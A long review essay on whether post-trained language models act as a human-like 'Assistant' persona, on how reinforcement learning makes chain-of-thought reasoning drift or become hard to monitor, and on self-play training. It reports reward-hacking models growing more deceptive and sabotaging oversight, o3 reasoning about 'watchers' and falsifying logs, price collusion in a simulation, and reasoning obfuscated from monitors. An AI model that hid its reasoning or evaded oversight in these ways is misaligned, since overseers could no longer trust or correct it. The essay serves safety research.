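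Another of their results is perhaps more relevant to strategic training. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This fits the idea that the models took on the character of someone who cheats but isn't thoroughly evil, and it also fits the idea that they learned a set of habits that help a system beat a grader.

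Bad behaviour seems to involve losing a good character as well as gaining a bad one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that can make a misaligned model behave well again but do little to make a good model misbehave. Several relate to answering questions or giving advice.

### Villains on the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this work on four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). After they fine-tuned a model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, 17 to 35% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the advice. After fine-tuning on good advice in the same subjects, at most 0.5% were misaligned.

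They then chose about 30 features per model that seemed to represent things like manipulation, mockery or attempts to make a chatbot drop its rules. Strengthening a single feature in one well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. Only a fifth of the chosen features had any such effect. But they also tested randomly chosen features in three of the models, and these produced almost no misaligned answers, so a feature's meaning does help predict its effect.

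To find out where the features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them. These documents were a stand-in for the models' pre-training data, which isn't public. The text that activated the features had recurring themes of villains, domination and harmful agency, which fits the persona selection model well.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on these human-written documents, which didn't reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning did reliably cause it after they had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers. They conclude that relevant content isn't enough, and that either the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing plays an important part.

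Supporters of the persona selection model can explain why the format matters: a story about a villain is evidence about the villain rather than about the Assistant, while the Assistant's character shows in answers given in its own voice. But if machine-written phrasing matters more than the format, this explanation would be hard to defend, because human and machine phrasing of the same answer should imply much the same character. Wang and colleagues also found that natural human data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

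### Explained afterwards, or predicted?

One commenter on the essay objected that its argument would have fit the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, the commenter argued, supporters would have said that it correctly inferred a well-meaning but badly trained programmer. He wanted predictions written down before the results were known.

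One of the essay's authors replied that the code in the experiment didn't look careless. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples included an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. He also argued that the relevant comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, and he seems right. Under Bayes's rule, malice becomes more likely whenever a malicious programmer would write such code more often than the average character would, even if malicious programmers are rare. But the size of the change depends on the starting probabilities, which nobody seems to have measured. So one can predict from the argument that a model will become somewhat more hostile, but not whether it will be hostile in 1% of its answers or 30%. The commenter conceded that the result with the bird names was harder to explain away.

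Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closer to a real forecast. They found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. From the network's activity on a question before fine-tuning, they could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the original model already contains information about which questions it will later answer badly. The result doesn't directly test the persona selection model, because the earlier activity could be informative for reasons unrelated to characters.

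### How human is an assistant?

Marks and colleagues also cite the way assistants talk. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did.

Developers train assistants to sound friendly, so some of this resemblance is deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the essay, acknowledges "some truth" in this explanation. The model's panic while playing a video game is better evidence than friendliness, because developers have no obvious reason to reward panic.

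Assistants also make mistakes that people don't. Some have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model's limited ability. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it, and the reader doesn't conclude that the character is an alien. This explanation is plausible, but if human-like behaviour supports the argument and strange behaviour only reflects the model's poor portrayal of the character, very little could count against the argument. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as hidden messages, would be evidence against it.

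Another commenter thought that calling assistants "astonishingly" human-like was an overstatement. He bet that a language model trained on an alien civilisation's text would have more in common with our language models than our models have with us. Unlike a person, a model can write an entire program in one go without getting tired or bored, then begin the next session with no memory of it. Someone replied that what a network learns depends heavily on its data. A model trained on English text can predict how a person will respond to a moral dilemma, which a model trained only on Klingon text couldn't do. Both points seem right, since the first is mostly about how models work and the second is about what they can represent.

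### What might be behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a recognisable character, it may not explain everything the system does. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices in a business simulation, the goal could have belonged to the Assistant or to something else in the network. Marks and colleagues compare several accounts of what else it might be.

Some people picture a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network is an agent with its own, possibly inscrutable, goals, and it plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. We would then learn little about what the system will do in extreme situations by studying the Assistant, because the agent could stop playing that role.

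The opposite view is that the network is a neutral simulator, which Marks and colleagues compare to an operating system. On this view, only the simulated characters have goals, so someone who fully understood the Assistant could predict the system's behavior, apart from errors in the simulation.

An intermediate possibility is a mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to keep several versions of the Assistant available, estimate whether the user is getting bored, and switch versions when that happens. The system as a whole would then behave as if it wanted to hold the user's attention, even if none of the characters had that goal.

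A switching mechanism could also deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know. A commenter proposed checking whether a probe trained to detect ordinary lying would also detect the switch. If it didn't, a developer could inspect the Assistant for dishonesty, find none, and still have a system that misleads people.

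Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple, with an effective goal that people could guess from what post-training rewarded. The commenter who proposed the probe test asked why the mechanism couldn't grow more sophisticated, and more alien, as developers do more post-training. Marks and colleagues agreed that possibilities exist between a simple switch and a full agent. The difference matters in practice because, as *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* observes, what an alignment method achieves depends on how much of a model's behaviour its character explains.

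### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues tried to observe the network when it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result of the flip, and the network has to predict the user's next word.

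Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted "heads" with a probability of 88% and "tails" with a probability of 1%. A neutral simulator should have rated them about equally, since the Assistant's preferences don't affect a user's coin. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks that the model likes and dislikes, swapping which task went with heads. The model consistently gave a higher probability to the side matched with the task it liked. Before post-training, the model usually gave each side about 50%.

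This counts against the strictest version of the neutral simulator, in which post-training changes only the character, but it doesn't clearly favour any of the other pictures. If there is an agent behind the Assistant character, it may have picked up the Assistant's preferences. Or the network may have learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Or the Assistant's traits may appear in everything the network writes, including the words of other characters.

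Leakage seems the simplest explanation, because the preference is the Assistant's own. An agent with alien goals would have no obvious reason to prefer a puzzle about dice. But the experiment can't rule out such an agent, and Marks and colleagues don't think their observations give much evidence for any of the explanations.

The researchers found some evidence against the alien agent when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the request as if it were part of a data file, much as a model without post-training would. The researchers generally see no sign of consistent goals outside conversations. This is mildly reassuring, though an agent that revealed itself only in rare situations would pass the same test.

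### When post-training gets much larger

Marks and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't cover systems like AlphaZero. A network that learns chess or Go from random weights has learned no characters, so any goal-directed behaviour it develops can't come from one. Reinforcement learning alone can therefore produce agency that isn't based on a persona. The question is whether it also does so in a network already trained on human text.

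Proponents give two main reasons to think that language models mostly stay human-like after post-training. The first is that, as some developers believe, post-training largely draws out abilities the model already has. For example, a model that has seen both good and bad code can write good code before post-training, but often doesn't because good code isn't always the most likely continuation. The second is that the model can already simulate characters, which is a convenient way to pursue goals, and training tends to reuse what is already there, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

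Evidence is mixed on whether post-training teaches language models new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data. This suggests that further training can't easily add abilities that models lack after pre-training. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to gain new abilities.

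These results may not conflict, since they involve different tasks and some skills may be easier to add than others. The chess result matters more here because chess is a strategic game. If fine-tuning can teach a language model to solve puzzles it previously could not solve, it might also teach methods of reasoning that appear nowhere in human text.

However, a model can gain new abilities without gaining new goals, and Marks and colleagues explicitly allow for new abilities. No character in the pre-training data knows how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model learns in post-training that the Assistant knows how. Similarly, the Assistant could become a brilliant chess player and otherwise remain the same character. One commenter asked why post-training should be able to add abilities but not inclinations. The essay has no real answer to this, and that gap is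 probably the weakest point in the argument as applied to strategic training.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training on a much larger scale would create more opportunities for agency that isn't based on a character. They also expect the argument to weaken if developers train models on tasks that no character could plausibly perform, such as directly running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Competing against other AIs might be another such task. But people also bargain, bluff and compete, so a model could do fairly well by simulating someone who is good at these things.

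Heavy reinforcement learning might also change the Assistant character without replacing it with an alien agent. A commenter raised this possibility by quoting from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which developers intensively train a helpful and honest assistant to succeed at long tasks. Its idea of honesty shifts until it no longer rules out convenient falsehoods. It first gathers resources and flatters people to be more helpful, but eventually does these things for their own sake. One of the essay's authors suggested that the result would descend from the Assistant as a bat's wing descends from a forelimb, without resembling any character in the pre-training data. People who knew that data well would then have little advantage in predicting it.

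How much reinforcement learning this would take is unknown. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues say they didn't find their account any worse at predicting what assistants do, but they describe this as an intuition and offer no measurements. A better test would be to save copies of a model at several stages of reinforcement learning, predict each copy's behaviour from the Assistant's traits, and see whether the predictions get worse.

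## What reinforcement learning does to written reasoning

People can read what a language model writes before it answers, whereas AlphaZero gives no readable reasons for its moves. A developer who sees a coding model write that it will fake a test result can probably predict what it will do next. Such predictions work only while the text stays readable and reflects, at least partly, how the model reaches its answer. Reinforcement learning can make the text harder to read and less closely related to that process.

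Most of the training discussed here used mathematics and code. Such problems don't adapt to the model or work against it, so the results bear only indirectly on training against opponents. The underlying cause is similar, though. The negotiating agents drifted away from English because their reward depended on the deal and not on the wording.

### A reward that ignores the working

Let *x* be a question, *z* the written reasoning and *y* the final answer. The probability that a model gives the answer *y* is

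*P*(*y* | *x*) = the sum over all *z* of *P*(*z* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

When developers reward only correct answers, training makes correct answers more likely. Clear English and a jumble of words earn the same reward if they lead to the correct answer equally often. Training also makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the answer.

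Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on how far a model's text can move from human language. Training a model to copy worked solutions does set a limit, because it penalises the model for departing from them. They measure drift as the average, over questions, of

the sum over *z* and *y* of *P*_human(*z*, *y* | *x*) × log[*P*_human(*z*, *y* | *x*) / *P*_model(*z*, *y* | *x*)]

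which is large when the model rarely writes what people would write. They stress that the reward permits drift without causing it. Reinforcement learning often finds solutions close to the original model, and then the wording may hardly change.

Under another of their theorems, any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. Their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and human answers include mistakes, which weakens the theorem's more worrying implication that readable reasoning would always reduce performance. Suppose people get a problem right 60% of the time. A model that writes excellent English and almost never gets the problem wrong gives very little probability to the wrong answers people give the other 40% of the time, so its measured drift grows without limit as its errors become rarer.

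Sullivan and Koller accept that all the drift in this theorem could come from the answers, but argue that if a model kept people's faulty reasoning and attached correct answers to it, the meaning of the words would have changed. That's true, but a model could also write correct reasoning in plain English, as the best human solvers do. Sullivan and Koller haven't tested this theorem experimentally.

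### Four results that look alike

People often call a model's reasoning weird, which can mean at least four things. The model may compress its reasoning, expressing the same content in fewer words, for example by leaving out verbs. Its words may undergo semantic drift, where familiar words take on new meanings or uses. It may produce useless repetition, which does nothing for the answer. The network may also do reasoning that never appears in the text, even when the text is easy to read.

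A reader can learn a shorthand or a new vocabulary, and can skip repetition, but can't read reasoning that the model never wrote down.

### Shorthand that people already use

Many developers penalise long reasoning during training because it costs money to run. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the condensed style of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as a product of this kind of training. One might expect this pressure to push models towards an efficient, private shorthand.

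*The unintelligibility is ours*, a post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, examines the written reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty. Given puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model started in fairly complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and abbreviated the animals' names.

The abbreviations didn't reduce the number of tokens, the units in which models read and write text. A token is often a whole word. "Dog" is one token, but the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and 1a3orn found that it would have taken 89 with the words written out. The model seems to have copied the way people shorten words. It also sometimes switched to Chinese, and one Chinese phrase contained an error that people make when typing phonetically, because two characters share the pronunciation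 *dào*.

This is good evidence that the shorthand came from human notes, at least in these hand-picked examples. People may still be unable to read it, though. One commenter compared such reasoning to personal notes on a phone, which might make sense only to the person who wrote them.

Language mixing can have another cause. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined a small model at successive stages of reinforcement learning and found that language mixing rose from 25% to 100%. When the model attempted the same problem several times, the attempts that mixed languages scored higher on average, so training reinforced the mixing.

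### Jose's fourteen models

The best-known and most disputed measurements of illegible reasoning come from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025). Jose gave 14 models hard science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four had not gone through this kind of reinforcement learning, though two had been trained on R1's output.

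Jose split the reasoning into chunks of about 5,000 characters, and a language model scored each chunk, with higher scores for less legible text. A chunk scoring 3 might be a little condensed, while one scoring above 5 was hard to follow. Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, then returned to clear prose for its answer. On a chemistry question, R1 began sensibly but later wrote about "guilty ethan" and "sulfuric Isaac". Legibility fell as the reasoning went on and was lower on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek made R1 from, almost never wrote this way, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

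Jose then tested whether the illegible text was useful. He cut off QwQ's reasoning where a chunk first scored 6 or more and made the model answer from what was left. Wrong answers rose by 36%. His abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy. The figures could both be right if QwQ initially answered about 40% of the questions correctly. However, cutting the reasoning short also removed any useful work that came later, so it might have lowered accuracy even if all the text had been legible. Cutting legible reasoning at the same point would have shown how much of the fall came from stopping early.

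In another test, Jose sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and measured the correlation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. If illegible text were a more powerful way to think, the illegible attempts should have succeeded more often. The average correlation was 0.061, on a scale from −1 to 1, so legibility was almost unrelated to correctness.

Jose considered three explanations for the odd text. It might be a meaningless by-product of unstable training, or a compressed code that works better than English. He favoured a third, which he called vestigial reasoning. In this view, the odd words have no meaning themselves, but the model has come to rely on them as cues for its next step.

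### The same model on another server

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and found its reasoning almost always readable. DeepSeek published the model, so many companies run it on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make it produce random words. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of R1 using Jose's code but a different hosting company, with three attempts at each of 100 questions.

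| | Jose's run | nostalgebraist's run |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new attempts scored above 5. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Part of that fall is to be expected, because nostalgebraist had picked questions on which the first run went badly. Still, R1 was more readable and more accurate on the second server, which suggests the first was faulty.

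Jose found this convincing and conceded that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. He added that the scoring model had marked down some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He thought the results of the two QwQ tests might still be valid, though he wasn't confident that QwQ's servers had worked properly either. The paper is therefore weak evidence about how often reinforcement learning makes reasoning illegible. The near-zero correlation may be more reliable, and it counts against the idea of a superior private language.

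### The vocabulary of o3

The evidence from OpenAI's o3 is harder to dismiss because OpenAI ran the model itself. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published some of o3's reasoning. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* reports that o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while deciding to lie about scientific data.

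These words appeared repeatedly. According to a commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, the September 2025 paper found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. At that rate, a word that normally appears once in ten million words would appear about once in every 170. The odd words were more common on science questions than in tests of scheming, so they don't look like a code for hiding bad behaviour. 1a3orn had suspected that the published examples were extremely selective, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures.

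*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines copies of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It studies "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor a task beyond what the task describes.

Early in training, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more, and more often to refer to an overseer or scoring system outside the scenario. The evaluation organisation METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's tests to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out this may not have been a simple mistake, because in their own tests the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation.

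This is semantic drift, and it's harder to notice than "disclaim disclaim". Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms because each looks like an ordinary word. Someone searching the reasoning for mentions of a grader would miss a sentence about watchers. But once readers know the new meaning, they can follow the sentence.

The post is also relevant to the persona selection model. When o3 misbehaved, its reasoning never showed the "bad boy" character that had appeared in a model rewarded for bad advice, and it wasn't clear from the text why o3 misbehaved. So reinforcement learning apparently led to misbehaviour without bringing out a recognisably bad character. That doesn't make o3's thinking alien, since students also try to guess what an examiner wants.

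Most of o3's repetition seems to have appeared after safety training began. In the discussion under 1a3orn's post, Schoen reports that copies saved before safety training had far less of the "disclaim disclaim" kind of text, although words were already changing meaning. OpenAI's safety training acted directly on the reasoning by having the model imitate examples, which Schoen hadn't expected to make the text worse. The passages that people quote most often as evidence of an alien language may therefore show little about the effects of rewarding correct answers.

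### Settings that produce nonsense

Outsiders can't retrain o3, but they can try different training pressures on small models. Julian H, RohanS and colleagues did this in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the research mentoring programme SPAR. They took small models that had learned to reason by training on R1's output and trained them further on maths problems.

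The most effective setting was a high sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable text, models learning school maths gradually wrote more nonsense while their accuracy held steady or improved. At 1.3, or without the bonus, they wrote little or no nonsense. The same odd words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate training runs. But the reasoning that led to the answer was still written in plain language between the nonsense words, which the model seemed to have learned to ignore.

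They also rewarded models for departing from their original writing style. The models usually solved the problem in readable text, then added hundreds of punctuation marks or other junk. This was the easiest way to write differently without getting the answer wrong. At a low temperature of 0.3, models trained with the same reward often still wrote fully readable text.

To see whether pressure for brevity would produce a useful shorthand, they set a target length and used the reward

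1 if the answer is correct (0 otherwise) − 0.002 × the difference between actual and target length

A correct answer of 270 tokens with a target of 10 would therefore earn 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. With longer training and a target of 50, a model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens but mostly stopped doing useful reasoning in them. A gentler version of this training reduced the average to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Julian H and colleagues found no good example of reasoning that was compressed, illegible and still useful.

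A reader described the opposite problem. He was training a model to forecast events, and its reasoning got shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help much. When he rewarded it for writing about 1,000 tokens, it began to ramble, and when he raised the target to 1,600, it wrote complete gibberish. He had deleted his logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model may pad its reasoning with nonsense when it has to write more than is useful for the task.

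Sullivan and Koller got a different result without unusual settings. They trained three small models on school maths, either by copying human solutions or by reinforcement learning, and repeated each run five times. To measure legibility, they showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning learned from human solutions, even between models of similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

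They think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing after its answer. Llama and Gemma solved few at first and had to learn something new. If this is right, drift is most likely on tasks that are new to a model, which are the ones developers most want it to learn. But the comparison covers only three models, so some other difference between Qwen and the others could be responsible.

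Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after training to copy human solutions. Hanabi agents had a similar problem: they couldn't understand partners from other training runs. But the comparison favors copying, because all the models trained that way had learned from the same human text.

### Is drift the default?

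In 2026, Schoen, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist argued about what these results mean for the most advanced models. None of them thinks models are inventing a complete new language, and all three think the repetition in o3's reasoning is mostly useless. They disagree about whether words will drift by default when developers reward only the answer.

Schoen thinks reinforcement learning will make models' written reasoning hard to read unless developers apply some pressure for readable text. His evidence is o3 and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without first showing it readable examples. DeepSeek's researchers reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. They gave R1 readable examples to fix this, so Schoen doesn't count R1's clarity as evidence against his view. He doesn't count the Claude models' clarity either, because Anthropic trained some of them directly on their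 reasoning and later ones partly on text from earlier ones.

By contrast, nostalgebraist sees o3 as the exception. Many other developers' models, including some that are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning, write much more ordinary English. A model that starts reinforcement learning with a clear style may keep it. 1a3orn similarly thinks that a model's style depends largely on the reasoning it trains on before reinforcement learning, and suspects that GPT-5 picked up its odd words by training on o3's output. If so, GPT-5 isn't a second, independent case of drift.

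The strongest objection to Schoen is that his position seems to fit any result, since he can count illegible reasoning as support and attribute legible reasoning to developer pressure that nobody knows about. That seems fair, but the other side has a similar problem. Nobody in the discussion could name an advanced model that stayed readable and had definitely been through long training with no pressure on its reasoning. Outsiders also can't tell a good starting style from a later correction by reading the reasoning, because both can produce the same text.

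An experiment could test whether unreadable reasoning comes from the examples a model starts with or from reinforcement learning itself. Researchers could take copies of one model not yet trained to reason and give some of them examples of clear reasoning, others examples in o3's style, and the rest none. All the copies would then get the same long reinforcement learning on hard new problems, with no reward for length or readability. If the copies given clear examples stayed readable, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn would be largely right. If words changed their meanings in every copy, Schoen would be largely right. Training a second set of copies with a length penalty would show how much the penalty contributes.

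Julian H and colleagues relay a suggestion for testing whether odd words help a model reason. Researchers would train new models on the same reasoning with and without those words, then compare how well the two groups perform.

The existing small experiments fit the idea that starting style matters fairly well. Julian H and colleagues began with models that already wrote clear reasoning, and these mostly stayed readable under ordinary settings. Sullivan and Koller began with models that had not been trained to write this way, and two of the three drifted. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question, and all the models were far smaller than o3.

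### The price of readable text

Rewarding a model for reasoning in one language can reduce drift, but it sometimes lowers performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that this reward made the reasoning of R1-Zero's successor easier to read but lowered its performance. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model of the same name that received a bonus of 0.1 when the question, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. The bonus almost eliminated language mixing without lowering the model's performance on reasoning tasks.

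A model can also earn a reward without doing what its developers want. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for reasoning in a chosen language. It used enough of that language to pass an automatic check but still wrote a lot of Chinese and English.

Another method makes readable reasoning help a model get the answer. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a weaker model that doesn't change during training sometimes takes over partway through the stronger model's reasoning. The stronger model therefore gets more reward if the weaker one can continue its reasoning. Its word choice stayed closer to the weaker model's than under ordinary training. Lewis and colleagues had used a fixed partner in much the same way to keep their negotiators' English readable. Training with a fixed partner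 ensures that another model can follow the text, which probably helps people follow it too.

Developers can put pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to give safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too, even if the developers never score the reasoning. The model may generalise from safe-looking answers to safe-looking reasoning, or such reasoning may earn more reward by making a safe-looking answer more likely. This makes the dispute over drift harder to settle, because a developer who honestly reports applying no pressure to the reasoning may still have applied some.

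*Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that the early stages of reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning a better guide to what the model is doing, but that this effect depends heavily on the training data.

### Rewriting the reasoning on purpose

Drift happens without any intention to hide something. A model that could deliberately reshape its reasoning would be a different problem, because it might write whatever would satisfy a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in 2026, tested 13 models for this ability. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words.

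The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing, then continued to fail. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly, while longer reasoning lowered them. In one small open model, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths.

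This is reassuring about deliberate disguise. If a model can't avoid a word when asked to, it probably can't keep a secret plan out of its reasoning. But avoiding a word is only a stand-in for hiding a motive, and OpenAI says it doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low. The result has no bearing on drift, since a model's wording can change without the model controlling it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

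### Reasoning that is never written down

A model's design partly determines how much it could work out without writing. A transformer, the standard design, passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The model can carry out a longer sequence of steps by writing a token and then using it as input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest sequence of steps a network can carry out without passing through anything people can read.

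*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that if written tokens count as readable, a standard transformer's opaque serial depth (how much it can compute in sequence without producing readable text) is proportional to its number of layers. A 50-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can pass information through up to 50,000 layers in sequence, but through only about 50 between one token and the next. Long, step-by-step planning would therefore have to go through the text.

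This limit is useful only to the extent that people can read the text. The definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* does not count text as opaque because of any normal post-training, including reinforcement learning, so the measure would stay the same even if the words had drifted until nobody could follow them. Developers could also remove the limit by building models that pass internal activity from step to step instead of words, as *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* discusses.

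Current models can already do easier tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests how much a task depends on written reasoning by replacing every token of that reasoning with the same neutral token. If a model still gets the answer right, it can't have depended on the meaning of the words.

Clear reasoning can also leave out the real reason for an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. At least one argument must have been wrong, and a consistent preference for yes would explain both answers better than the arguments do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise cautions that readable steps tempt people to assume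 the model followed them.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran into this problem in a test where o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. At the end of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about oversight or grading in 54.9% of attempts and misbehaved in 95.2%. After safety training, the released version reasoned about oversight or grading in 2.7% of attempts and misbehaved in 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or still considers who is watching but no longer writes it down.

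## Language models trained by competing

In some newer experiments, a language model trains against an opponent that improves, a rival for the same customers or a checker that learns to catch its mistakes, rather than on a fixed set of maths problems. This is closer to how AlphaZero trained, except that the language models start from human text. Their reasoning mostly stayed recognisable, though the games were small and the training was short. Competition made the models clearer or more deceptive depending on what was rewarded.

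### Both sides of a small game

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both sides of three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. On each turn, the model reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives its move. It is scored only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training makes what the winner wrote more likely and what the loser wrote less likely. Because the model plays against itself, its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does.

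Going first in noughts and crosses is an advantage, so a win for the first player is weaker evidence of good reasoning than a win for the second. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average, *b*, of the results for each role in each game, and train on

*A* = *R* − *b*

where *R* is the result of the latest game. If the first player averages 0.6, a win counts as 0.4 and a loss as −1.6. Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%. So unstable self-play can leave a developer with no reasoning to read. But the model also got much worse at maths, so it hadn't found a better way to think without words.

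With the correction, playing games raised scores on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model:

| Model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
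| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which haven't had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already gone through post-training and gained 2 points or less. This suggests that self-play mostly developed abilities that ordinary post-training also develops.

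The opponent did matter. Training failed against an opponent that moved at random. Against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its test scores improved less than with self-play. In self-play, the model won about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training, so the two were always closely matched. These results fit the autocurriculum idea, which predicts that a learner will stop improving once its opponent does.

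To see what the model had learned, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify its reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games and 28% of solutions, and looked for patterns in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. In one poker hand, the model held a jack, the lowest card, and faced a bet. It reasoned that calling would lose two chips and folding would lose one, so it folded.

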